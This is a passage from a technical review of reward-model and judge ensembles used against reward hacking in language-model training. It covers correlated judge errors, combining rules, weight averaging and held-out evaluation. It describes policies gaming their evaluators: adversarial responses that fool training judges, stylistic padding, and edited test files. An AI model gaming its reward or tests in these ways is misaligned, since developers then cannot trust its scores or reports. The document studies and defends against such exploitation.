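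The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and if further judges had the same correlation, no panel could exceed about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

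Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Kohli gave all nine judges the same change each time, so these tests don't show whether giving each judge a different prompt would make their errors less alike.

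The effective number of judges was low even on less ambiguous items. It was 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has a fixed correct answer for each pair. Ambiguous items could have exaggerated the overall result, because nine judges who reasonably reject a debatable majority label appear to share an error, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Human errors were correlated too, but much less. Ten labels drawn at random from the human annotations had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

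Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it would be if the judges erred independently. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A policy trained to satisfy such a panel would have many shared mistakes to exploit, but Kohli measured errors on a fixed set of items and didn't optimize anything against the panel.

### Shared error doesn't show in the scores

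Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that, without further information or assumptions, a developer cannot detect shared errors by examining the members' scores.

They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. If each member's error is a shared part s plus an independent part u, and the members' scales are properly aligned, then

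Var(mean error) = Var(s) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared part appears only in the first formula. If four members have Var(s) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2, their mean error has a variance of 1.05 and their average disagreement is 0.15. If another four have Var(s) = 0.1 and Var(u) = 2, the variance is 0.6 and the disagreement is 1.5. The members of the second ensemble disagree ten times as much, but their mean is more accurate.

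To prove this, let q be the true quality of each response and h any feature of responses that averages zero. Suppose true quality were q + h instead of q, and every member's error were smaller by h. Every score would be the same, and so would anything calculated from the scores. If all the members give extra points for goblins, their scores are equally consistent with goblins making responses better and with every member overrating goblins. Only a measure of quality from outside the ensemble can distinguish these two explanations.

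This gives a second reason for the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found. Their ensemble members were similar, so they probably shared much of their error, and disagreement cannot reveal shared error. Disagreement can still identify responses on which individual members go wrong, but low disagreement only shows that the members are consistent with one another.

### How far an ensemble can be optimized

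Afrin and Shihab then ask how far the remaining error can push the ensemble's score for the response chosen by best-of-n selection above that response's true quality. This overstatement can't exceed the largest mean error among the n responses, so they need to bound that maximum.

Assume that the mean error has variance v and a normal distribution, or tails at least as thin. For any positive number t, the expected maximum is at most

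(log n)/t + tv/2

The bound is lowest at t = √(2 log n / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log n)

The same error on every response to a prompt would add a constant to this bound. The selected response may also be worse than the best one available. The expected loss is at most twice the bound, because the ensemble can both overrate the response it selects and underrate the best one.

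Since v is σ² divided by the effective number of members, the formula can be used to calculate how much more search is safe with an ensemble. Four members with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.6, so log n can be 1.6 times as large for the same bound. If a developer would trust one reward model to choose among 32 responses, this ensemble could choose among 256 with the same bound. An unlimited number of members with the same correlation would raise the limit only to 1,024 responses.

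The calculation assumes that errors have thin tails, but many exploits don't fit that assumption. For example, an empty opener that a judge marks as correct is a rare response with a very large error. The bound also applies to a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the mean error still averages zero after each step. Reinforcement learning makes overrated responses more common, which pushes the average error above zero. Afrin and Shihab say that their result doesn't cover unrestricted training of this kind.

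### An audit with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles of existing reward models from three families: three versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral. In the first audit, two small language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. A separate Llama reward model measured true quality on 200 test prompts.

A four-member ensemble of two DeBERTa models, Gemma and Mistral was equivalent to 1.56 independent members for the first language model and 1.49 for the second. These figures may be too low, because noise in the Llama model's scores looks like an error that all members share. A proposed correction uses two outside measures of quality. Compared with one DeBERTa model, the ensemble reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The loss relative to the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for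 the first and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. Part of the change may come from which models were added, since the comparison always began with the same DeBERTa model.

The second audit removed that problem by testing all 31 combinations of the five reward models. It used school mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, so the quality measure was also more reliable. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem. Using all five reward models instead of one raised the chance of selecting a correct answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Overstatement fell by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139) on a scale where a correct answer scores 1.

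Six ways of using the five members gave almost the same results on the 120 test problems:

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single member, chosen on other data | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the members' error covariances | 13 |
| CARE, a method that models shared influences on the scores | 11 |

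No rule was reliably better than the mean. But the rules ranked above the mean beat it by only one correct answer, so the audit could easily have missed a real difference. The audit covered one type of task and one very weak language model, which got only about 3% of its answers right, and it didn't involve training a policy.

For 44 of the 120 problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, but the mean of all five reward models still selected a wrong answer for 32 of those 44.

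## Combining ensemble scores during training

In Afrin and Shihab's audit, no way of combining the scores of five reward models was reliably better than taking their mean. But the audit only covered picking the best of 32 answers. Reinforcement learning goes on much longer, so how the scores are combined could matter more there.

### The rules and what they assume

Let r₁(y) to r_J(y) be the scores that J members give a response y, with mean m(y) and variance v(y). The main ways to turn them into one training score R(y) are:

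- The mean: R(y) = m(y).
- Worst-case scoring: R(y) = the lowest of r₁(y), …, r_J(y).
- An uncertainty penalty: R(y) = m(y) − c × v(y), where c sets its strength. Some experiments subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead.
- Weight averaging: R(y) = the score from a single network with weights φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_J) / J, where φ_j stands for the weights of member j.

The first three methods run every member on every response, so scoring with five members takes about five times as much computation as scoring with one. Weight averaging also requires training all the members, but the averaged model then scores each response once.

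Averaging the scores relies on the members' errors cancelling out. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers reward models drawn from a distribution whose average is the true reward. It proves that, as the number of members n grows, the true reward of the policy optimal for their mean approaches that of the best policy under the same KL penalty, at a rate of 1/√n. Quadrupling the ensemble therefore halves the bound on the shortfall. The assumption that the distribution averages to the true reward fails when the members share errors.

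Worst-case scoring works only if at least one ensemble member doesn't overrate the response, while the uncertainty penalty works only if the overrated responses are the ones members disagree on.

The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so with the same c the penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the scores. A penalty based on the standard deviation avoids this.

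### Five small reward models in 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. Its models were tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but its rules for combining scores are still the standard comparison in later work.

The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. For each of 46,000 instructions, the starting policy wrote two responses and the gold model picked the better one. One version of the dataset kept these labels, and another had 25% of them flipped because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

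Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Most experiments used models with 44 million parameters, and others used models with 7 million or 1.3 billion. Coste and colleagues optimized against the ensembles with best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, and with 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

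Under best-of-n with the original labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. With flipped labels the gain was about 75%, and only the mean overoptimized. Even so, the three rules produced about equally good final responses, which beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time with the mean, 58.3% with worst-case scoring and 58.2% with the uncertainty penalty.

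The rules differed more under PPO. The table shows win rates, measured with the gold model, against single reward models with flipped labels. The variance penalty used c = 0.5.

| Optimization and size of each member | Mean | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
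| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The penalty beat the mean by at most 4 points under best-of-n, but by 7 to 8 points under PPO. With the smallest members under PPO, worst-case scoring reached 57.9%, close to the penalty. The PPO figures had standard deviations of 3 to 4 points across the five single reward models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### A small KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, worst-case scoring and the uncertainty penalty reduced overoptimization under PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced its final gold score. For averaging the ensemble's scores with flipped labels, the best KL penalty was 0.1.

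The gold score also held up when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. They conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop training early, which is too strong a claim to base on one dataset and small models, particularly since they chose the KL penalty for each rule by looking at the gold score.

The ensemble members' disagreement during training helps explain the results. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% with an uncertainty penalty of c = 0.1. So the policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some members overrated and others didn't.

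Randomly flipped labels probably make ensembles look better than they would with human data. The flips don't favour any particular kind of response, as a consistent preference among annotators would, so ensemble members can fit them in different ways and then disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and found smaller differences between the rules. On their conversation task with a KL penalty of 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the gold score from 0.04 to 0.24 with the smallest reward models but lowered it slightly, from 2.48 to 2.40, with the largest. Penalizing disagreement may help most when the reward models are weak enough for the policy to exploit them badly.

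Sample answers in Coste and colleagues' appendix show an error that no combining rule caught. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that Seattle–Tacoma was "a major hub". The policies trained with worst-case scoring and the uncertainty penalty wrote more varied answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles to the south. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably couldn't detect the wrong distances, so these errors wouldn't have made their scores diverge.

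Four-member ensembles did nearly as well as five-member ensembles in most cases, and noticeably better than three-member ones. Validation loss didn't predict which reward models were safe to optimize. The member with the highest loss didn't overoptimize under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did.

### Merging the members into one network

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, introduced weight averaging for reward models. It is surprising that this works, because a network's score isn't a linear function of its weights. It depends on an empirical regularity called linear mode connectivity. For two reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and any t between 0 and 1,

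accuracy of (1 − t)φ₁ + tφ₂ ≥ (1 − t) × accuracy of φ₁ + t × accuracy of φ₂

so a network between the two is at least as accurate as the weighted average of their accuracies. The regularity fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. Weight averaging therefore can't use members with separate pretraining, which in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments were the more useful kind.

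Ramé and colleagues made their members differ by varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate. They also started members from different checkpoints of the fine-tuning run that precedes reward modelling. Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward model's training worked less well.

One argument for averaging the members' weights instead of their scores is that it handles wrong labels better. Each member memorizes wrong labels in its own way, but all of them learn the features that predict preferences throughout the data. Averaging the weights keeps these shared features and weakens the memorization, whereas averaging the scores preserves it. By the same argument, weight averaging would keep a preference for longer responses if every member learned it from the data.

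On a summarization task, the gold score still rose and then fell, but averaging more reward models (2, 6 and then 10) raised the score and delayed its decline. In the main result, the policy trained with weight averaging won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. According to a reply in an online discussion of *WARM*, a language model judged these comparisons using an established AI-labelling method.

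Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one network. They make eight copies of its feed-forward layers, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. These copies are called experts. One expert is always active, and a small routing component picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, they merge the experts back into one set of weights:

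merged weights = 0.75 × always-active expert + 0.25 × weighted average of the other seven

The weights in that average are learned from 1,000 preference pairs. The merged reward model takes about 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 responses, the same as an ordinary one, while an ensemble of four takes 1,544 milliseconds. Training takes about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four for the ensemble.

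Fu and Xue trained policies using PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model and a KL penalty of 0.01. They had GPT-4.1 nano compare the results. The table shows the merged model's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent's reward model | Four routed experts active: wins–losses | Six routed experts active: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 30.6%–23.9% | 36.4%–21.3% |
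| Mean of four | 11.8%–17.1% | 22.0%–17.6% |
| Worst case of four | 27.0%–9.6% | 28.3%–11.5% |
| Uncertainty penalty with four | 16.5%–9.6% | 23.9%–13.7% |

The version with six routed experts beat every ensemble, though it beat the mean only narrowly. The mean was probably the best of the three ensemble rules, judging by how each did against the merged models. Coste and colleagues found the reverse under PPO. One reason for the difference may be that Fu and Xue didn't flip any labels.

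Merging didn't stop overoptimization. The gold score still fell after its peak, although it stayed well above the gold score from training with the ordinary reward model. The result was also sensitive to the weight of the always-active expert. At a weight of 0.1, the gold score declined late in training while the merged model's own score rose. All these reward models were weak. On one set of human preferences, the ordinary model was right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged model was right 57.6% of the time.

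### No direct test of random draws

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares training on one randomly drawn evaluator with training on the mean of the same evaluators, whether the draw is made for each response, each batch or each phase of training. The nearest evidence comes from learned simulators and from Egashira and colleagues, who alternated between a faulty checker and a perfect one.

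Developers have started to use random draws anyway. *AgentTune* (2026), a software package for training language models that use tools, picks the wording of the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed prompt. However, the judge is meant mainly for evaluation after training.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) still lists ensembles of judges or prompts as future work. The policies in that study learned to write adversarial responses that scored well with their training judge and also on a common benchmark that uses a stronger judge. A random draw between those two judges would probably have rewarded the responses too.

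An experiment that averaged evaluators' scores suggests what to expect from choosing an evaluator at random. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families judged solutions to school mathematics problems. One was the policy itself and the other three stayed fixed. The reward was their mean log-probability of answering "Yes" when asked about a solution. Using four evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but after an initial improvement, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

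Averaging the logarithms of the scores already makes the objective somewhat risk-averse, so the policy probably found solutions that most or all of the evaluators accepted. Scoring each solution with one randomly drawn evaluator would have had the same optimum, so it might have delayed the decline but probably would not have prevented it.

Random draws could still be useful for saving computation. Suppose the members' mean score varies between responses with variance V, and the members' scores for one response differ with variance D. A developer who can afford nJ evaluations can have all J members score n responses, or have one random member score each of nJ responses. The variance of the average score is V/n in the first case and (V + D)/(nJ) in the second, so drawing gives a more precise estimate whenever

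D < (J − 1) × V

With five members, averaging gives the better estimate only if D is more than four times V. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to generate the extra responses, which is usually more than a reward model needs but can be less than a judge needs to reason at length.

### Good answers that cautious rules reject

Suppose an answer to a mathematics problem uses an unusual but correct method. Four members give it 0.9, and the fifth, which was not trained on the method, gives it 0.2. All five give a routine answer 0.7. The unusual answer scores higher than the routine one under the mean (0.76) and the median (0.9), but lower under worst-case scoring (0.2).

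The effect of the uncertainty penalty depends on how disagreement is measured and on the scale of the scores. Subtracting half the variance leaves the unusual answer at 0.72, still ahead of the routine answer's 0.7, but subtracting half the standard deviation leaves it at 0.62, and it loses. If the members had scored from 0 to 10, subtracting half the variance would have left the unusual answer at 3.7, far below the routine answer's 7.

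An exploit that four of the five ensemble members accept and one scores low could produce the same scores as a good response that one member misjudges. Any rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so a developer has to decide whether rewarding the exploit or penalizing the good response is the worse mistake.

Worst-case scoring becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores for a response are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Worst-case scoring therefore works like an uncertainty penalty, but its strength depends on the ensemble's size instead of being set directly. A member with erratic scores will often give the lowest one, so the least reliable member can have the most influence on training.

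Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses division instead of subtraction:

adjusted value = mean / [1 + c × (disagreement between value estimates + disagreement between annotators) / 2]

with c = 2. The main tests are toy problems in which an agent moves around a grid. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and trap squares pay 4 points that don't count towards the true objective. On a 10 × 10 grid, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. In another test, an ensemble without the discount hardly reduced them, from 16.2 to 14.8 per episode.

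The toy problem's design made the traps easy to recognize. One of the simulated annotators gave much noisier ratings on trap squares than anywhere else, so disagreement indicated a trap. Real annotators may all be fooled by the same exploit and rate it similarly, in which case disagreement would not reveal it.

The agent also achieved little apart from avoiding traps. Its true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for standard learning. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, an agent that used all 40 steps without reaching the goal would also score −4.0, although Singha reports that the tested agent converged on the goal. Singha acknowledges that the method could suppress useful exploration.

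The formula has another problem with reward models, whose scores can be negative. When the mean is negative, more disagreement would raise the adjusted value, because dividing by a larger number brings the mean closer to zero. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the value cover only positive means.

### Caution earlier in training

A developer can also make the policy cautious before training it on the ensemble's scores. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made later exploitation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three levels of a coefficient β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting model. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on the mean score of three reward models, and measured true quality by accuracy on school mathematics problems.

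Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up how much more the ensemble's score rose than true accuracy did, each relative to its starting level. This total increased from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. They suggest that a cautious policy writes less varied responses, which leaves it fewer ways to improve its true accuracy, so it soon starts exploiting the reward models' errors.

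The evidence for this is weak:

- There are only three values of β, and they also set the strength of the penalty during the later reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the earlier training.
- The gap between the ensemble's relative score and relative accuracy was negative most of the time, and the damage measure ignores negative values. At the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero.
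- The variety of the policies' output, measured by entropy, was nearly the same at all three levels, at 0.81 to 0.82.
- The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with β or stays the same, which contradicts the proposition it is supposed to support.

The study also used the mean throughout, so it isn't evidence against worst-case scoring or uncertainty penalties. But it is a reason to check whether a cautious first stage of training makes the second stage safer.

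### Keeping the policy close to the reward model's data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the policy writes and leaves the reward model's scores unchanged. Mouret and colleagues similarly kept their simulator and steered the search towards behaviours it simulated well.

The reward model gets a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the responses it trained on. If that output gives a token no probability in its context, the method calls the token unsupported. During reinforcement learning, a value network normally estimates the future reward after each token. The method replaces its target with the lowest possible value after an unsupported token and leaves it unchanged after a supported one:

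value of a token = usual estimate, if the token is supported

value of a token = lowest possible value, otherwise

A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages movement towards responses that the reward model can judge well.

Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens identify unreliable scores by comparing each response from training with one the initial policy generated for the same prompt. The reward model and the gold model ranked the two responses the same way 75.91% of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens, and 58.10% of the time when they contained unsupported ones.

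They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including worst-case scoring and an uncertainty penalty with four members. As these methods overoptimized, the number of unsupported tokens in each response rose sharply. With the restriction, that number stayed low, and the gold score kept rising and finished highest with all three reward models. It was still improving at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to decline.

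This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' suggestion that ensemble members extrapolate in the same way when responses are far from their training data. Checking a response's tokens against that data can detect some of the resulting errors, but it doesn't help when the reward model misjudges familiar text. ChatGPT's references to goblins, for example, would have passed the check if the training responses also mentioned goblins.

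The method can also be too cautious, since a good answer may need a word that never appears in that context in the training data. Dai and colleagues note that prompts unlike those in the data are a separate problem, because the reward model may be unable to judge any response to them reliably.

### Choosing a rule

The evidence supports only rough recommendations. Most of it comes from small models, and the studies disagree about whether cautious rules beat the mean.

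| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Light optimization, such as best-of-n with a small n | Mean |
| Long reinforcement learning, with members that have different loopholes | Uncertainty penalty and a small KL penalty |
| Accepting an exploit is much worse than rejecting good answers | Worst-case scoring, after removing erratic members |
| One member is often wrong, in either direction | Median, or the mean without that member |
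| One evaluation per response, with members from one pretrained model | Weight averaging |
| One evaluation per response, with members from different model families | Random draw, though nobody has compared it with the mean |
| Errors mainly on responses unlike the reward model's data | Restriction to supported tokens, or a stronger KL penalty |
| The same error in every member | None of these rules; the developer needs new labels or a different kind of evaluator |

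Before using any rule that compares ensemble members' raw reward-model scores, a developer should shift each member's scores to a common zero point and then divide them by that member's typical spread. Judges that grade on the same fixed scale need less adjustment, but one may still be stricter than the others.

A developer with a limited budget should first compare an ensemble with one larger reward model, which did better than an ensemble of five smaller ones in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. If the ensemble is worth its cost, four or five members are probably enough when they differ only in their seeds. The developer also needs fresh human judgements or another outside measure of quality to set the strength of any uncertainty penalty.

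## Testing whether exploitation has fallen

Nothing directly measures the true quality of an essay, so someone training a language model on open-ended tasks can't check it the way a roboticist checks a controller, by running it on the robot. The usual substitute is a second measure not used in training. It has to be accurate on the responses the trained policy writes, and its mistakes have to differ from those of the training evaluators.

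### Substitutes for a real trial

| Held-out measure | Best suited to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | Questions with a known answer | Everything about a response except the answer |
| Evaluator from another model family | Open-ended writing | Errors common to both families |
| Gold reward model | Scoring many checkpoints cheaply | Biases in the preference data it shares with the training evaluators |
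| Human review | Final comparisons between a few policies | Errors that reviewers can't spot, and reviewers' own biases |

An exact verifier is the closest equivalent to a real trial, but it only works if the policy sometimes succeeds. Afrin and Shihab tried to use HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every problem, so the verifier gave every response the same score.

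Held-out tests, which the policy never sees, are a common check on code. *EvilGenie* compares them with two other detectors, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files, and verifies all three against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection little. Ordinary bugs can also make a program fail held-out tests, so a failure doesn't prove that the policy cheated.

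A gold reward model may be only slightly better than the evaluators it is meant to check. In Eisenstein and colleagues' conversation task, the gold model agreed with human annotators on 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 69.2% for the largest training reward models. The gap was wider on Reddit summaries, at 79.5% compared with 71.4%. As a further check, the team showed each pair of responses to PaLM 2 in both orders, collected eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

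Testing the policy with a reward model trained on separate preference data helps, but may not be enough. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on different parts of their preference data, one to train the policy and one to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two models shared pretraining data, so the gap may understate the exploitation.

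Held-out evaluators from different families can also contradict each other. Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama and a Mistral reward model on eight responses per prompt. On school mathematics, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. When at least one response was correct, the Llama model ranked a correct one first 73% of the time and the Mistral model did so 66% of the time. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so an experiment's conclusion could depend on which model the experimenter chose.

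Human review is expensive, so it is better used at the end of an experiment than at every checkpoint. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Reviewers shouldn't know which policy wrote which response.

### How one noisy reference creates shared error

Suppose a reference gives each response its true quality q plus an error η of its own. A researcher who subtracts the reference from member j's score measures

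r_j − (q + η) = e_j − η

where e_j is the member's real error. The same −η appears in every member's measured error. If η is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to every variance and to every covariance between members. The members' disagreement stays the same, because η cancels when one member's score is compared with another's.

For example, suppose an ensemble has four members with independent errors of variance 1, and the reference's error also has variance 1. Each measured error then has variance 2, and each pair of measured errors has covariance 1. The apparent correlation is therefore 0.5, and the ensemble seems equivalent to 1.6 independent members rather than 4.

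Afrin and Shihab correct this with a second reference. Let ē be the mean of the members' errors, and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the two references. Instead of squaring one measured error, they multiply the two. If all the errors average zero, the product averages

Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₁) − Cov(ē, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

When the references' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, only Var(ē) remains. In a simulation where the correct value was 0.625, a single reference with noise variance 1 gave 1.626, while two references gave 0.623.

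If the two references share an error that the members lack, the estimate is too high. An error that the members also share is more dangerous. If the members and both references all give the same bonus to lists and make no other mistakes, ē, η₁ and η₂ are identical, and the corrected estimate of the error is zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, rather than two similar language models.

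### A guarantee that says nothing at realistic sizes

The corrected estimate also leads to a guarantee for best-of-n selection. The policy writes two responses to each of m prompts. Let Δ₁ be the difference between the two responses in ensemble score minus first reference, and Δ₂ the same difference with the second reference. Using differences removes any constant that the ensemble adds to every response to a prompt. Then

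estimated error variance = average of Δ₁Δ₂ / 2

upper limit = estimate + C₁C₂ √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible sizes of Δ₁ and Δ₂, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low.

Afrin and Shihab applied this to school mathematics with 80 pairs of responses. The first reference was whether a response matched the known answer, and the second was a reward model. The typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the margin added to it was 0.61. The resulting guarantee was valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and n, because it never ruled out even the largest error the scale allowed. They calculate that reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

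Even that many pairs wouldn't make the guarantee useful here. With v as the upper limit on the variance and c as the largest possible error, the bound on the selected response's error is

√(2v log(n/δ)) + (c/3) log(n/δ)

The second term of the bound doesn't depend on the number of pairs. With the paper's values of c = 2 and δ = 0.025, it is 4.8 for n = 32, although no error can exceed 2. The paper's tighter version of the bound would still be about 3.3 at 100,000 pairs. On tasks like this one, a developer learns more by measuring how often the selected answer is correct.

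### High correlation with labels can mislead

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human labels. Of the 54 language-model judges tested in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also passed a test of agreement beyond chance.

Correlation is especially misleading when the judge chooses among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average.

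Most of the variation was between prompts: 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels. A judge can earn a respectable correlation by recognizing that some prompts get worse answers than others, which is no help in picking one of the four. Landesberg measures that ability as

share of possible gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is an average quality. GPT-5 captured 21.0% of the possible gain, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time. Landesberg then ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

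| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

An evaluator's measured correlation also depends on the choice of test answers. Adding a deliberately bad answer for each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the four similar answers. A held-out evaluator for a training experiment therefore needs testing on responses from the policies it will compare.

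Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the comparisons between answers were ties. When Landesberg asked it to compare pairs directly, the share of possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 matched pairs. However, in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Averaging an ensemble's scores could improve selection just by breaking ties, because the mean of five coarse scores takes more distinct values than one score does. Experimenters should record the tie rate before attributing a gain to members cancelling each other's errors.

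Landesberg tested fixed judges without training a policy against them, so a developer would have to repeat these measurements on later checkpoints.

### Stress tests for the score itself

Another approach is to test where a higher score comes from. According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2026 method by Akter and colleagues makes controlled changes to the evaluator's inputs to separate sensitivity to exploitable features from improvements in content.

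A developer could apply the idea to a trained policy by first changing the style of its responses and keeping the content. This would mean removing the headings, cutting stock phrases and restoring the original length. If training had raised the average score by 2 points, but the gain shrank to 0.8 after the same edits to both the old and new policies' responses, then about 1.2 points depended on style. The developer could then keep the style and damage the content, for instance by replacing a correct figure with a wrong one. If the score hardly changes, it barely depends on whether the figures are correct.

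These tests require edits whose effect on quality is known, but they don't require a reference for true quality. They can only detect whether the score depends on features that someone thought to change. A policy that can no longer raise its score by padding its answers may start giving more confident-sounding answers instead, so the edits should also cover features that the remedy wasn't designed to address.

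### A trial of random draws against the alternatives

The missing comparison between random draws and averages would be fairly simple to run. Its main conditions would be:

| Training score | Evaluations per response | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | Shows how much exploitation there is to prevent |
| Mean of five | 5 | Shows the effect of averaging |
| One of five, drawn for each response | 1 | Has the same optimum as the mean, with more variance |
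| Lowest of five | 5 | Tests the most cautious rule |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 5 | Tests an adjustable amount of caution |

A larger single evaluator with the same running cost as five small ones would make a useful sixth condition. The trial could then proceed as follows:

1. Train a pool of ten evaluators, with separate pretraining if possible. For each seed, draw five of them and use the same five in every condition. The unused five show how much of the score carries over to new members built in the same way.
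2. Give every rule the same number of attempts to tune its settings, using prompts kept apart from the final test.
3. Train until held-out quality has clearly peaked and fallen with a single evaluator. If it never falls, the trial can't show that a rule prevents overoptimization.
4. Save checkpoints at set KL divergences, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 nats, and compare the rules at equal KL. Then compare them again at equal total compute.
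5. Measure quality with an exact verifier where possible and with two held-out evaluators elsewhere. Send a sample of responses from the final policies to human reviewers.

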